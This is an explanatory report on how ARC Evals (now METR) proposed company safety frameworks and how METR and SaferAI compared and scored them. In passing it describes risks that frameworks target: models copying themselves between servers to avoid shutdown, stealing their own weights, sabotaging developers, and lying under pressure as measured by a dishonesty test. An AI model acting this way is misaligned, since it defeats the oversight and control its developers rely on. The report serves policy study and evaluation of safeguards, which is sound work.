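# METR, SaferAI and other outside groups that shaped and compared AI developers' safety frameworks

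## How ARC Evals proposed company safety frameworks in 2023

A safety framework is a document in which a company that trains advanced general-purpose AI models sets out how it will test them for severe risks and what it will do if it finds any. These risks could kill thousands of people. For example, a model might help someone build a biological weapon, or copy itself from server to server and avoid attempts to shut it down. Most frameworks describe several capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards, such as filters that block harmful requests or tighter security around the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it). Some frameworks also contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or deploying a model if the required safeguards are not ready.

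Anthropic calls its safety framework a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. None of them existed before September 2023. The idea came largely from a small outside research group then called ARC Evals and now METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Other outside groups have since compared the frameworks, and the French nonprofit SaferAI has graded them. By 2025 their form had settled enough for METR to release a template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which takes the perspective of a hypothetical developer and draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

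### Barnes, Christiano and the origin of the idea

Beth Barnes founded ARC Evals as a team within the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit of former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. Barnes had also worked at OpenAI, where, according to METR's profile of her, she checked code models for misalignment before release. Her team designed evaluations, or "evals", by imagining how a catastrophe might happen and working back to a task that a model could be tested on. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the team early access to GPT-4 and Claude to run these evaluations.

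ARC Evals announced on 19 September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and on 4 December 2023 it became a separate nonprofit named METR (both dates are from *Updates*, METR's list of its own posts). Barnes, who became head of research in April 2024, is now chief executive, and Chris Painter, who ran most of the policy work, is president. METR is funded mainly by donations. It reports that it has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models.

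Draft slides for a 2023 conference talk, *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* (Barnes and Chan, 2023), contain an early form of the plan. Barnes and Chan described a scenario heading towards an AI catastrophe in which people run evals, see danger and set standards, and they hoped this would gain about a year at the critical moment. They also asked why a company would agree to such a standard. One of their answers was that a conditional commitment is a "free lunch", presumably because a company that doubts the danger will ever arrive gives up nothing today.

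Barnes, Christiano and their colleague Hjalmar Wijk had been working out what companies should commit to since about late 2022, as Barnes recalled in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan (2024), *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. They first considered asking each company to argue that its model was safe and to submit the argument for review. They then tried to write a common standard that would prescribe particular safeguards after particular test results, but the companies differed too much. Google already had teams and isolated machines for handling protected Gmail data, so it could reach a high level of security fairly easily, while OpenAI had no such team. A single rule would have needed many exceptions or been far stricter than necessary for most companies. So they settled on letting each company state its own red lines, and hoped that outside pressure would lead companies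 to tighten them over time.

### The proposal of 26 September 2023

ARC Evals published its proposal as *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a page that now appears under METR's name. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* defines an RSP as a policy that states how capable a model the developer can handle safely with its current safeguards, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to deploy models or scale them up further until the safeguards improve. "Scaling" here includes better tools, prompting and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) as well as larger training runs, since these can also make a model more dangerous.

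Under ARC Evals' proposal, a good RSP has five components. Limits are the observations that would show it is unsafe, or may well be unsafe, to continue; later frameworks call them capability thresholds. Protections are the safeguards needed to contain catastrophic risk. Evaluation covers the procedures for catching early signs that a model is approaching a limit. Response covers whether the developer is ready to pause if a model passes a limit and the safeguards cannot catch up quickly. Barnes later told Filan that this was where she would most want to push companies. She wanted developers to write "if our security does not meet this standard, we will not continue" rather than "we will have good security", which only describes an aim. Accountability covers how outsiders can check that the developer is following its policy, how they can criticise the policy, and what prevents the developer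 from changing it hastily or secretly.

The page uses biological weapons as an example. Someone with enough expertise could probably build a dangerous one today, and a future language model might supply that expertise by guiding a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols. A developer whose model could do this would have to make sure that no user, inside or outside the company, could get the model to help with such a weapon. It would also have to protect the model's weights from theft, because a thief could strip out the restrictions.

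Under ARC Evals' proposal, a developer that cannot prevent misuse of a model must not deploy it at all, even to its own staff. If the developer cannot prevent theft, the model is a hazard as soon as it exists, so the developer must secure the weights as well as it can and build no more models with such dangerous abilities until its security is good enough. A developer that can prevent both may keep deploying. ARC Evals wanted to allow this because it expected the same abilities to arrive together with very useful ones, for example in medical research.

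A second example concerns "autonomous replication and adaptation", the capacity of an AI system to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. Such a system might steal its own weights. For an AI that could cause human extinction, or that could quickly lead to such a system by automating AI research, ARC Evals thought adequate safeguards might require scientific advances whose timing could not be predicted. In that case, an RSP might commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

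ARC Evals hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry, since both could accept a rule that stops development only when tests find danger. Such a rule depends on reliable tests, but ARC Evals' *Responsible Scaling Policies* concedes that the science of evaluations was very new and that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch real warning signs without constant false alarms. A commenter on the copy posted to LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI risk, argued that a commitment that depends on risk really depends on the risks people notice.

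The proposal also addressed the risk that careful developers would slow down while careless ones raced ahead, by suggesting a clause that developers could write into their own policies. Under this clause, a developer that believes other companies' continued scaling poses unacceptably high risks may in some scenarios keep scaling, even past its own limits. It must first have exhausted other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and it must keep working with governments towards limits that would bind every developer. It must also tell its employees, its board and state authorities, but not necessarily the public, that it is invoking the clause, that its scaling is no longer safe, and that its own systems are among those that pose an immediate risk of catastrophe.

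The acknowledgements credit Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design. They also thank Painter and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, for help with framing and language.

### Anthropic's policy, a week earlier

Anthropic had already acted on the proposal by the time it appeared. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), the first document of its kind, took effect on 19 September. The policy describes its commitments as written in the spirit of the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. In its announcement, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for "originating and spearheading" the approach. Barnes claimed somewhat less credit when she spoke to Filan. She recalled some independent development at Anthropic and said her group had mainly contributed the idea of building the policy around red lines.

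Anthropic's policy shows how one company filled in the five components. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the American biosafety levels for laboratories, and places the version of Claude available at the time at ASL-2. A model reaches ASL-3 if it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeds on half of a set of tasks that test for early signs of self-replication. Anthropic promised that before training such a model, it would have security good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights, and that states could do so only at significant expense.

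Anthropic was to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in technique. It aimed to set the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would be of real concern. A model that crossed the trigger point just after one test could grow at most fourfold before the next, so it would still be below the level of concern. If a test triggered and the safeguards for the next level were missing, Anthropic would stop training. It removed this pause commitment in 2026. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval, after consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

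Anthropic also included a narrower exception for dangerous rivals. It could imagine loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. Under ARC Evals' version, a developer's own judgement that its competitors were too risky could be enough, once the other options had failed.

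### Campos's objection

The most detailed criticism came a month later from Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, who had spent about ten months in European and international standards bodies and had been studying safety rules in dangerous industries, especially nuclear power. Campos (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, compared ARC Evals' components with ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, and found the central step missing. In ordinary risk management, people first decide how much risk is acceptable, in terms of likelihood and severity, and then try to show that the activity stays below that level. American regulators, for example, require that a reactor design keep the chance of core damage to one in 10,000 per year. An RSP instead starts from a capability threshold and includes no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is above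 or below it.

Campos cited Anthropic's policy, which called an ASL-3 model "unlikely" to survive on its own in the real world or to get past simple security. "Unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, which are very different risks, and if the event did occur, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or been unlucky. He also cited ARC Evals, which had suggested a bioweapons limit at the point where a model lets most people with a life sciences degree match someone with a specialised PhD. Campos asked whether it would be fine if only a tenth of them could.

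He also objected that RSPs contain no systematic search for risks. He argued that serious accidents tend to come from failures nobody had listed, and cited Chernobyl, where the engineers had thought the accident impossible. Forecasters and safety researchers he had asked put the annual chance of human extinction from an ASL-3 system above 1 per cent, and as high as 5 per cent given how poorly anyone could then measure capabilities. An informal poll of acquaintances is weak evidence for those figures, but it shows that people could at least attempt the estimate the policies left out.

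Campos called the provision on rivals the "white knight clause" and thought it nullified the commitments around it, because every developer believes it is one of the good ones and could therefore invoke it. He also doubted that the duty to admit using the clause to state authorities would help, because a government so inattentive that a company has to come to the rescue is unlikely to deter that company. He wanted the policies renamed "Voluntary Safety Commitments", with a statement at the top that they could not be shown to be sufficient and should not become public policy. He proposed that independent forecasters and risk experts estimate the dangers of an ASL-3 system.

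### The replies

The two best-known defences appeared before Campos's post. According to the dates in LessWrong's *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), an index of posts on the subject, Evan Hubinger published his on 14 October, Christiano followed on 24 October, and Campos posted late on 25 October. Both defences answer the same line of criticism, but they were published too early to respond to Campos himself.

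In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger (2023), an Anthropic researcher who disclosed that he had helped draft the company's policy, argued with campaigners for a pause in AI development. He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and so should push for that condition to be written into an RSP, which would make it a concrete demand. In his plan, companies adopt RSPs voluntarily for a short period before governments turn them into binding law. Once models might be capable of taking over, the law blocks further scaling until researchers understand the models' inner workings well enough to rule that danger out. He thought governments were good at handling cases where 80 per cent of an industry follows a standard and the rest do not.

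Hubinger and Campos disagreed outright about the search for unknown risks. Hubinger expected most dangerous capabilities to rise together, so that measuring almost any of them would give warning of the others. If he is right, Campos's exhaustive list matters much less. Hubinger added that researchers could test this correlation and change their approach if it didn't hold, but in October 2023 it was still an assumption.

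In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) wrote that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation, because not every company would adopt them, nobody would oversee them adequately, and the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. He supported them because he believed they made effective regulation more likely, and said he would have significant reservations if he thought they made it less likely. He wrote that a very good RSP, well carried out, might cut the risk tenfold but would still leave a great deal of it. He granted that people could reasonably object to calling a 1 per cent chance of extinction at the hands of private companies "responsible", and said the name might be wrong.

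Campos and Christiano agreed that the policies were insufficient and that the label could mislead. Neither Christiano nor Hubinger defended the clause on rivals in these posts. They differed from Campos in their political predictions. He expected companies to promote weak policies, and legislators, unable to tell them from strong ones, to write them into law with too little time left to correct them. A commenter on Campos's post complained that this was the real point of disagreement, yet he had given it only one small paragraph. The commenter expected AI's growing economic weight to keep creating new chances to legislate. The first results did not support the more optimistic view. A reader who reviewed Hubinger's post at the start of 2025 saw no likely route to reasonable policies at 80 per cent of companies if powerful AI came soon, and doubted that lasting regulation of American developers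 would arrive in time.

ARC Evals revised its page on 26 October 2023, the day after Campos's post. The original, preserved on LessWrong, had called RSPs "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of catastrophe. In the new version, ARC Evals wrote that widespread adoption of good RSPs would reduce risk compared with business as usual, but that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". It also changed a sentence that had called adopting an RSP a reliable signal that a developer "will in fact identify" the point of danger, so that adoption should "ideally" signal how likely the developer was to do so. In a footnote, ARC Evals attributed the change on regulation to unnamed readers who feared that it would seem to offer RSPs in place of regulation, or in place of an immediate global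 pause if one were achievable. It left the five components and the clause on rivals unchanged.

On 27 October, Karnofsky published a post saying that the world would pause now if the decision were his alone. Campos replied that he would love to see a statement like that at the top of ARC Evals' page. METR's current version of the page doesn't include one.

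## METR's side-by-side comparison of the frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) sorts passages from twelve safety frameworks under nine shared elements. For each element, METR explains in a paragraph why it matters, then quotes the relevant passages, usually with page numbers. A table near the front shows which frameworks contain which elements. Readers can see on one page how Amazon and Meta each plan to prevent model theft, for example, and check the quotations against the originals. Unlike SaferAI, METR does not score the frameworks.

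### From three frameworks to twelve

METR's comparison grew out of the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments; four more joined later. The comparison's first edition, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), quotes the main terms. Signatories promised to assess their models' risks, set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how they would stay below those thresholds, and say what they would do if a model reached them. In the extreme, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

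When METR published the first edition on 29 August 2024, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed frameworks. METR identified eight themes that the three documents shared and presented them as adding detail to the broad aims agreed at Seoul. The other signatories still had to write their frameworks and could use the comparison to see what the early ones contained. METR updated the document in November 2024, a month after Anthropic replaced its original policy with version 2.0.

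By March 2025 there were twelve frameworks, and METR turned its themes into a checklist. It split the theme of halting development and deployment in two, which brought the total to nine elements, and checked whether the nine newer frameworks had the same components as the first three. A checklist made this way favours frameworks that resemble the earliest ones. The framework from Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, has few of the nine elements, partly because it deals mainly with risks to Cohere's customers, such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

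The edition of 9 December 2025 included revised frameworks and added passages from the European Union's code of practice and a new Californian law, SB 53. METR's list of updates, which runs to 5 November 2026, shows no later edition. Several companies have revised their frameworks since that edition, so some of the counts below are out of date.

The twelve frameworks come from twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories. METR's separate index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that six of the other eight still had no framework in December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

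### What METR counted

The table gives the number of frameworks, out of twelve, in which METR found each element.

| Element | What METR looks for | March 2025 | December 2025 | Missing in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards | 9 | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Model weight security | Protection of the weights against theft | 11 | 11 | Naver |
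| Deployment safeguards | Measures such as refusals, filters and monitoring that keep users from exploiting dangerous abilities | 11 | 12 | None |
| Halting deployment | Conditions for holding back a model whose safeguards are not ready | 8 | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Halting development | Conditions for stopping further work on such a model | 7 | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full capability elicitation | Tests that try to bring out everything a model can do, for instance by giving it tools or extra training | 7 | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
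| Evaluation timing | When and how often the developer tests | 9 | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | Who checks, inside or outside the company, that it follows the framework | 10 | 12 | None |
| Policy updates | How the developer will revise the framework | 12 | 12 | None |

Six frameworks had all nine elements in December: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Cohere's framework had four.

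The most important gaps concern the Seoul commitments. Naver (a South Korean internet company), Cohere, Amazon and xAI had all signed these commitments, which provide for the possibility of not developing a model at all. Yet METR found no conditions for halting development in their frameworks, though all but Cohere's included conditions for holding back a release.

Changes between the two editions are harder to interpret. Six ticks appeared and one disappeared. Some of this reflects new commitments, since xAI had replaced a draft with a finished framework. But METR also newly credited Cohere with deployment safeguards and Meta with evaluation timing, even though in December it was still quoting documents that those companies described as their first versions. METR had apparently changed its reading of the same text, so a difference of one or two ticks is weak evidence that companies tightened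 their policies.

### What a single tick covers

The passages under "halting development" vary widely in wording, though each earns the same tick. Microsoft's is one of the firmest. If the company identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it writes, "we will pause development and deployment" until safeguards are adequate for the risk.

Google DeepMind never explicitly says that it will pause development. It gives examples of when it would be acceptable to keep developing a model that has reached a dangerous capability level. One is when the weights have the recommended level of security, or when "we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". Readers have to infer that development stops if no such circumstance applies, and the company decides whether one does.

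NVIDIA's entry is a single sentence about detecting risks early and having "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". It doesn't specify when a pause would be necessary or who would decide. METR also found no capability thresholds in NVIDIA's framework, so it is unclear what would trigger a pause.

The other five fall in between. G42 would pause development if it could not reach the required level of security, but would only restrict deployment if its deployment safeguards fell short. Meta would stop if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk. Under that wording, Meta might conclude that its model did not meet the condition if a rival's model already made the same attack possible.

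Capability thresholds vary just as widely. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Amazon compares its models with other publicly available research and tools, a baseline that will rise as those tools improve. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold but not Amazon's.

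xAI, meanwhile, sets a limit on how often its model answers a set of restricted biology and chemistry questions, which must be fewer than one in twenty. This measures how well the model refuses, and a model could pass while knowing exactly how to make a weapon. For loss of control, xAI requires a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers to neutral questions. By that standard, a model that lied 49 per cent of the time would be fit to deploy.

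Counting which frameworks include each element shows which ideas have become standard and which companies left something out. All twelve companies describe some form of oversight, for example, but five do not say that they will try to bring out a model's full abilities when they test it. That omission weakens everything else in a framework, because a developer that underestimates its model may never notice that it has crossed a threshold. The count cannot show whether a promise is firm, whether the safeguards would work, or whether the company follows its own policy. The quotations METR provides outside the table help readers judge how firm a promise is. METR is less careful in its conclusion, where it writes that if safeguards fall short, "the frameworks commit to halting development and/or deployment". This overstates NVIDIA's commitment and does not fit Cohere's framework at all.

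### What the European code and California's law require

Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The passages METR quotes from it cover all nine elements. A signatory must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached, and must test with state-of-the-art methods for drawing out a model's abilities. It may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. So the code requires a developer to stop, or at least to fix the problem before going on, but the developer sets the tiers and decides whether the risks are acceptable. METR notes that there is no consensus on what an "acceptable level" of risk is, which was one of Campos's complaints in 2023.

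The code also requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. According to METR's table of the threats each framework covers, only Google DeepMind's included all four in December 2025, if its misalignment category counts as loss of control. OpenAI's had listed persuasion in March but no longer did in December. METR cautions that such gaps do not necessarily mean a company is breaking the rules. The company may keep separate compliance documents or fall outside a rule's scope, the rule may not yet be in force, or METR may have missed something.

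Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least once a year, checking whether the framework is adequate and whether they have followed it, and must keep a log of changes. They must send the full text to the EU's AI Office within five business days of finalizing it. They have to publish only a summary, and only where that is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. These are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the most computationally demanding models. The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's approach to thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, third-party assessments and internal governance. It must also cover how the developer reviews risks before releasing a model or using one extensively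 in-house. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through routes such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that an AI system carries out without meaningful human oversight.

A developer must review its framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. A developer that fails to publish a proper framework, or to follow it, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for companies of this size. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty.

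METR found nothing in SB 53 to quote under halting development or full capability elicitation. The law requires developers to describe their approach and follow that description, but lets them decide most of what it contains. Microsoft's promise to pause would be definite enough for the attorney general to enforce, but it would be difficult to prove that a company had broken a promise to pause "when necessary". The law could therefore encourage developers to write vague commitments, although they must justify changes publicly, which makes it harder to weaken a strong commitment quietly.

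### METR as adviser and observer

METR calls *Common Elements* "descriptive, not prescriptive" and says it does not represent METR's recommendations. METR also says that listing a document in its index of frameworks, *Published company policies*, is not an endorsement. On the same page, however, it offers to support developers considering a framework and links to two example drafts, one of them for companies whose models are not yet at the frontier.

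The other draft is a template that METR released into the public domain in August 2025. It is more specific than most real frameworks. For instance, a model reaches its threshold for automated AI research if it succeeds half the time at realistic machine-learning projects that take human experts at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work. Before using such a model internally, the developer would need a written argument that it will not sabotage the company or set off an unsafe acceleration in AI progress, and approval from both a governance board and an outside organisation. METR warns in the draft that the safeguards it lists may not be sufficient, and describes both drafts as illustrations rather than recommendations.

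Even so, METR's template draws on its own survey of what companies do, so a developer that copied the template would probably earn all nine ticks in the next survey. METR proposed the idea of safety frameworks, offers to help draft them and reports on the results, so its counts are not a fully independent check on whether the idea worked.

METR also depends on the companies for access. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have worked with METR on pilot risk assessments and given it access to models and free computing credits. An earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, described its testing before releases as informal and said that METR did not yet have formal arrangements or access commitments. A company could presumably have withdrawn its cooperation at will, which would give any evaluator a reason to avoid ranking the companies it works with. Anyone can check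 the comparison's quotations against public documents, which limits the room for favouritism to judgements such as whether a sentence like NVIDIA's merits a tick.

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the British government's AI Security Institute. In August 2026 METR reported that it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, which receives the frameworks written under the EU code, on assessing loss of control.

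METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose any that remain in its reports on companies. Barnes has said she sold all her shares in OpenAI, her former employer, to minimise any real or perceived conflict. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), however, its confidentiality rules cover its dealings with AI companies, its policy work and its funding, and sort information into six levels from public to tightly restricted. METR may therefore have advised companies on their frameworks without the public knowing which ones.

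## How SaferAI and other groups score the frameworks

SaferAI, a French nonprofit founded by Siméon Campos, scores every framework on whether the company states how much risk it will accept and whether it searches for risks nobody has listed. Campos complained in 2023 that companies did neither.

Campos has since moved to the board, according to his OECD profile, *Siméon Campos*. Henry Papadatos, who led the creation of the ratings, became executive director in November 2025, according to Stackforce's career profile *Henry Papadatos*. SaferAI also helps write technical standards for the EU's AI Act. It advises leading AI companies on putting their safety frameworks into practice, according to BlueDot Impact's *Inside SaferAI*. Most of SaferAI's money in 2024 came from Founders Pledge, a nonprofit, and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

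### The ratings of 2024 and 2025

SaferAI published its first ratings on 2 October 2024 (Chow, 2024, *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*). It gave six companies marks out of 5 for how they looked for flaws in their models, modelled threats and reduced risks. Anthropic came first with 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate". It rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak", and Meta and the French developer Mistral AI "very weak". xAI got 0 because it had published almost nothing about risk management. Campos said the ratings filled a gap until governments made such assessments themselves.

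The second edition, of 17 July 2025, gave scores as percentages. Perrigo (2025) reported in TIME that Anthropic scored 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both fallen since the first edition. Anthropic's score in the first edition was 2.2 out of 5, or 44 per cent, so it had apparently lost nine points. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that Google DeepMind had previously scored twice as much as Meta. Meta's old score was 14 per cent, which would put Google DeepMind's at about 28.

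SaferAI changed which documents it considered between its 2024 and 2025 assessments, although Semafor also wrote that it had run the same analysis both times. In 2024 it considered all public documents, including research papers and system cards (the reports that companies publish about particular models). In 2025 it considered only the safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons for the change. A framework is a continuing commitment, while a system card may only record what a company did once. Large companies publish more, so reading everything favours them. System cards also vary in detail, even within the same company.

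These are good reasons, but they make the two falls hard to interpret. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of safety research, which could count toward its score in 2024 but not in 2025, so its score could have dropped even if nothing at the company had changed. Campos said the company did some good research but made few solid commitments in its policies. Part of Anthropic's fall was real, because it had dropped commitments on insider threats shortly before releasing its Claude 4 models. SaferAI would have to score the 2024 frameworks by the 2025 method to find out how large that part was.

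xAI's rise from 0 to 18 per cent is easier to explain, since it published a draft framework in February 2025. Meta published its framework the same month, though it probably also gained on Google DeepMind because research no longer counted.

### How SaferAI marks a framework

Stelling and colleagues, who include Campos and Papadatos, describe the current method in full. The third version of their paper, from 2026, covers the same twelve companies as METR's comparison. In it, they score Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which still contained the pause commitment.

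SaferAI scores frameworks on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups. Risk identification covers which dangers a company considers, whether it looks for new ones, and whether it works out step by step how harm could occur. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and what measurable thresholds follow from that. Risk treatment covers the safeguards and whether the company keeps checking that they work. Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the result. Within each group, SaferAI gives more weight to the criteria it considers more important.

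For each criterion, a researcher compares the framework with a checklist and awards 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A 0 means the framework doesn't mention the subject, and a 50 means it covers the subject moderately well but leaves important gaps. Anthropic, for example, got 100 on testing frequency for specifying both a time interval and an increase in computing power. Naver got 90 for promising tests every three months or after a sixfold increase in performance. Seven of the twelve companies got 10 or less on this criterion.

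Raters mark frameworks down for discretionary language, so "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". They reason that a framework should let outsiders examine a company's plans before a danger arrives, which outsiders can't do if the company hasn't committed to a plan.

The criteria on risk tolerance show how demanding the standard is. In the paper's example of an ideal statement, a company would accept less than a 1 per cent chance of more than $500 million in economic damage per year. No company's framework contains a statement like this. A description in words is enough for an easier criterion, on which Meta scored 75 per cent for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. xAI scored 50 per cent because it gave figures for misuse (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage) but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent for referring to a "heightened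 risk of severe harm" without defining it.

One researcher first scored governance and another scored everything else, then two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. There were 780 scores in all, one for each of twelve companies on each of 65 criteria. SaferAI publishes every score with the passages it is based on, the reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, so a company can see exactly where it disagrees.

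### The results

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
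| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

Some figures in the paper's text differ from those in its results table. G42's governance score, for instance, is 42 per cent in the text but 38 per cent in the table. Only the table's figures average to the published overall scores.

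No company reached 50 per cent in any of the four groups. Eight companies scored 0 on finding previously unknown risks, and the other four scored 10. The median score for measures against loss of control was also low, at 6 per cent, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it matched the best mark any company achieved on each criterion. It is 51 per cent, almost three times the median, which suggests that most companies could improve a great deal by copying provisions that others have already published. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). They point out that these other companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them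 out.

The ceiling for risk analysis and evaluation looks too low. It is 28 per cent, the same as OpenAI's score. By the paper's own definition, that could be correct only if no company had beaten OpenAI on any criterion in the group, and several did. For example, G42 got 90 per cent for stating how secure a dangerous model's weights must be, while OpenAI got 10. The overall ceiling is probably too low as well. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the low figure may mean good methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet, whereas good methods of governance exist but few companies adopt them. That may still be true, but the 28 per cent figure is poor evidence for it.

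### Why governance scores so low

METR found some form of accountability in all twelve frameworks, yet SaferAI's median score for governance is 20 per cent. Both results can be true because METR counts a framework as having accountability if it includes at least one arrangement for checking that the company follows it, while SaferAI splits governance into about twenty parts and scores each one.

Nine of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent on the procedure for deciding whether to develop or release a model. But ten got 0 for a management committee dedicated to risk, nine got 0 for an executive risk officer, and seven got 0 for internal audit. Google DeepMind got METR's tick but only 11 per cent from SaferAI, partly because its framework refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them.

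A company that combined the best governance practices of its peers would score 75 per cent. Those practices are spread across several companies. G42 has a risk committee, Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, and OpenAI and Naver provide for oversight by a board committee.

### How far to trust the marks

SaferAI scores companies on what they write, which may differ from what they do. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card (another name for a system card), although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. SaferAI still gave it 75 per cent for its commitments to disclose risks to the public. A company can also score too low if it has good internal practices but publishes little about them.

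An inadequate promise can also earn full marks. A company might define its capability thresholds clearly but set them so high that a dangerous model would never reach them, or it might commit to an audit and then hire an auditor who knows too little. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect either problem.

SaferAI borrowed its benchmark from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which developed their practices over decades, partly by learning from accidents. AI developers have had only a few years, and some of what SaferAI looks for, such as a credible estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, may not be available to anyone. The paper calls the benchmark aspirational for this reason. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent therefore doesn't mean that it has dealt with a third of the risk. There is still a case for the comparison, because regulators and investors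 can reasonably expect the same assurance from companies that warn of mass deaths as from a reactor operator.

Scoring also involves judgement. The highest score for stopping development when safeguards fall short was 50 per cent, which xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all received. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Microsoft, whose promise to pause is among the firmest that METR quotes, got 25 per cent or less. These scores are hard to reconcile with a rule that "may" scores lower than "will". There may be a good explanation, because the checklist also covers other things, such as whether a company would withdraw a model already in use.

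Small differences in the ranking mean little for the same reason. Meta's four scores of 23, 27, 20 and 15 average 21 per cent, and Google DeepMind's 22, 21, 27 and 11 average 20. If all the criteria had equal weight, raising one mark from 25 to 50 would add about 0.4 points to a company's overall score, so three such changes would put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta.

### SaferAI's part in G42's framework

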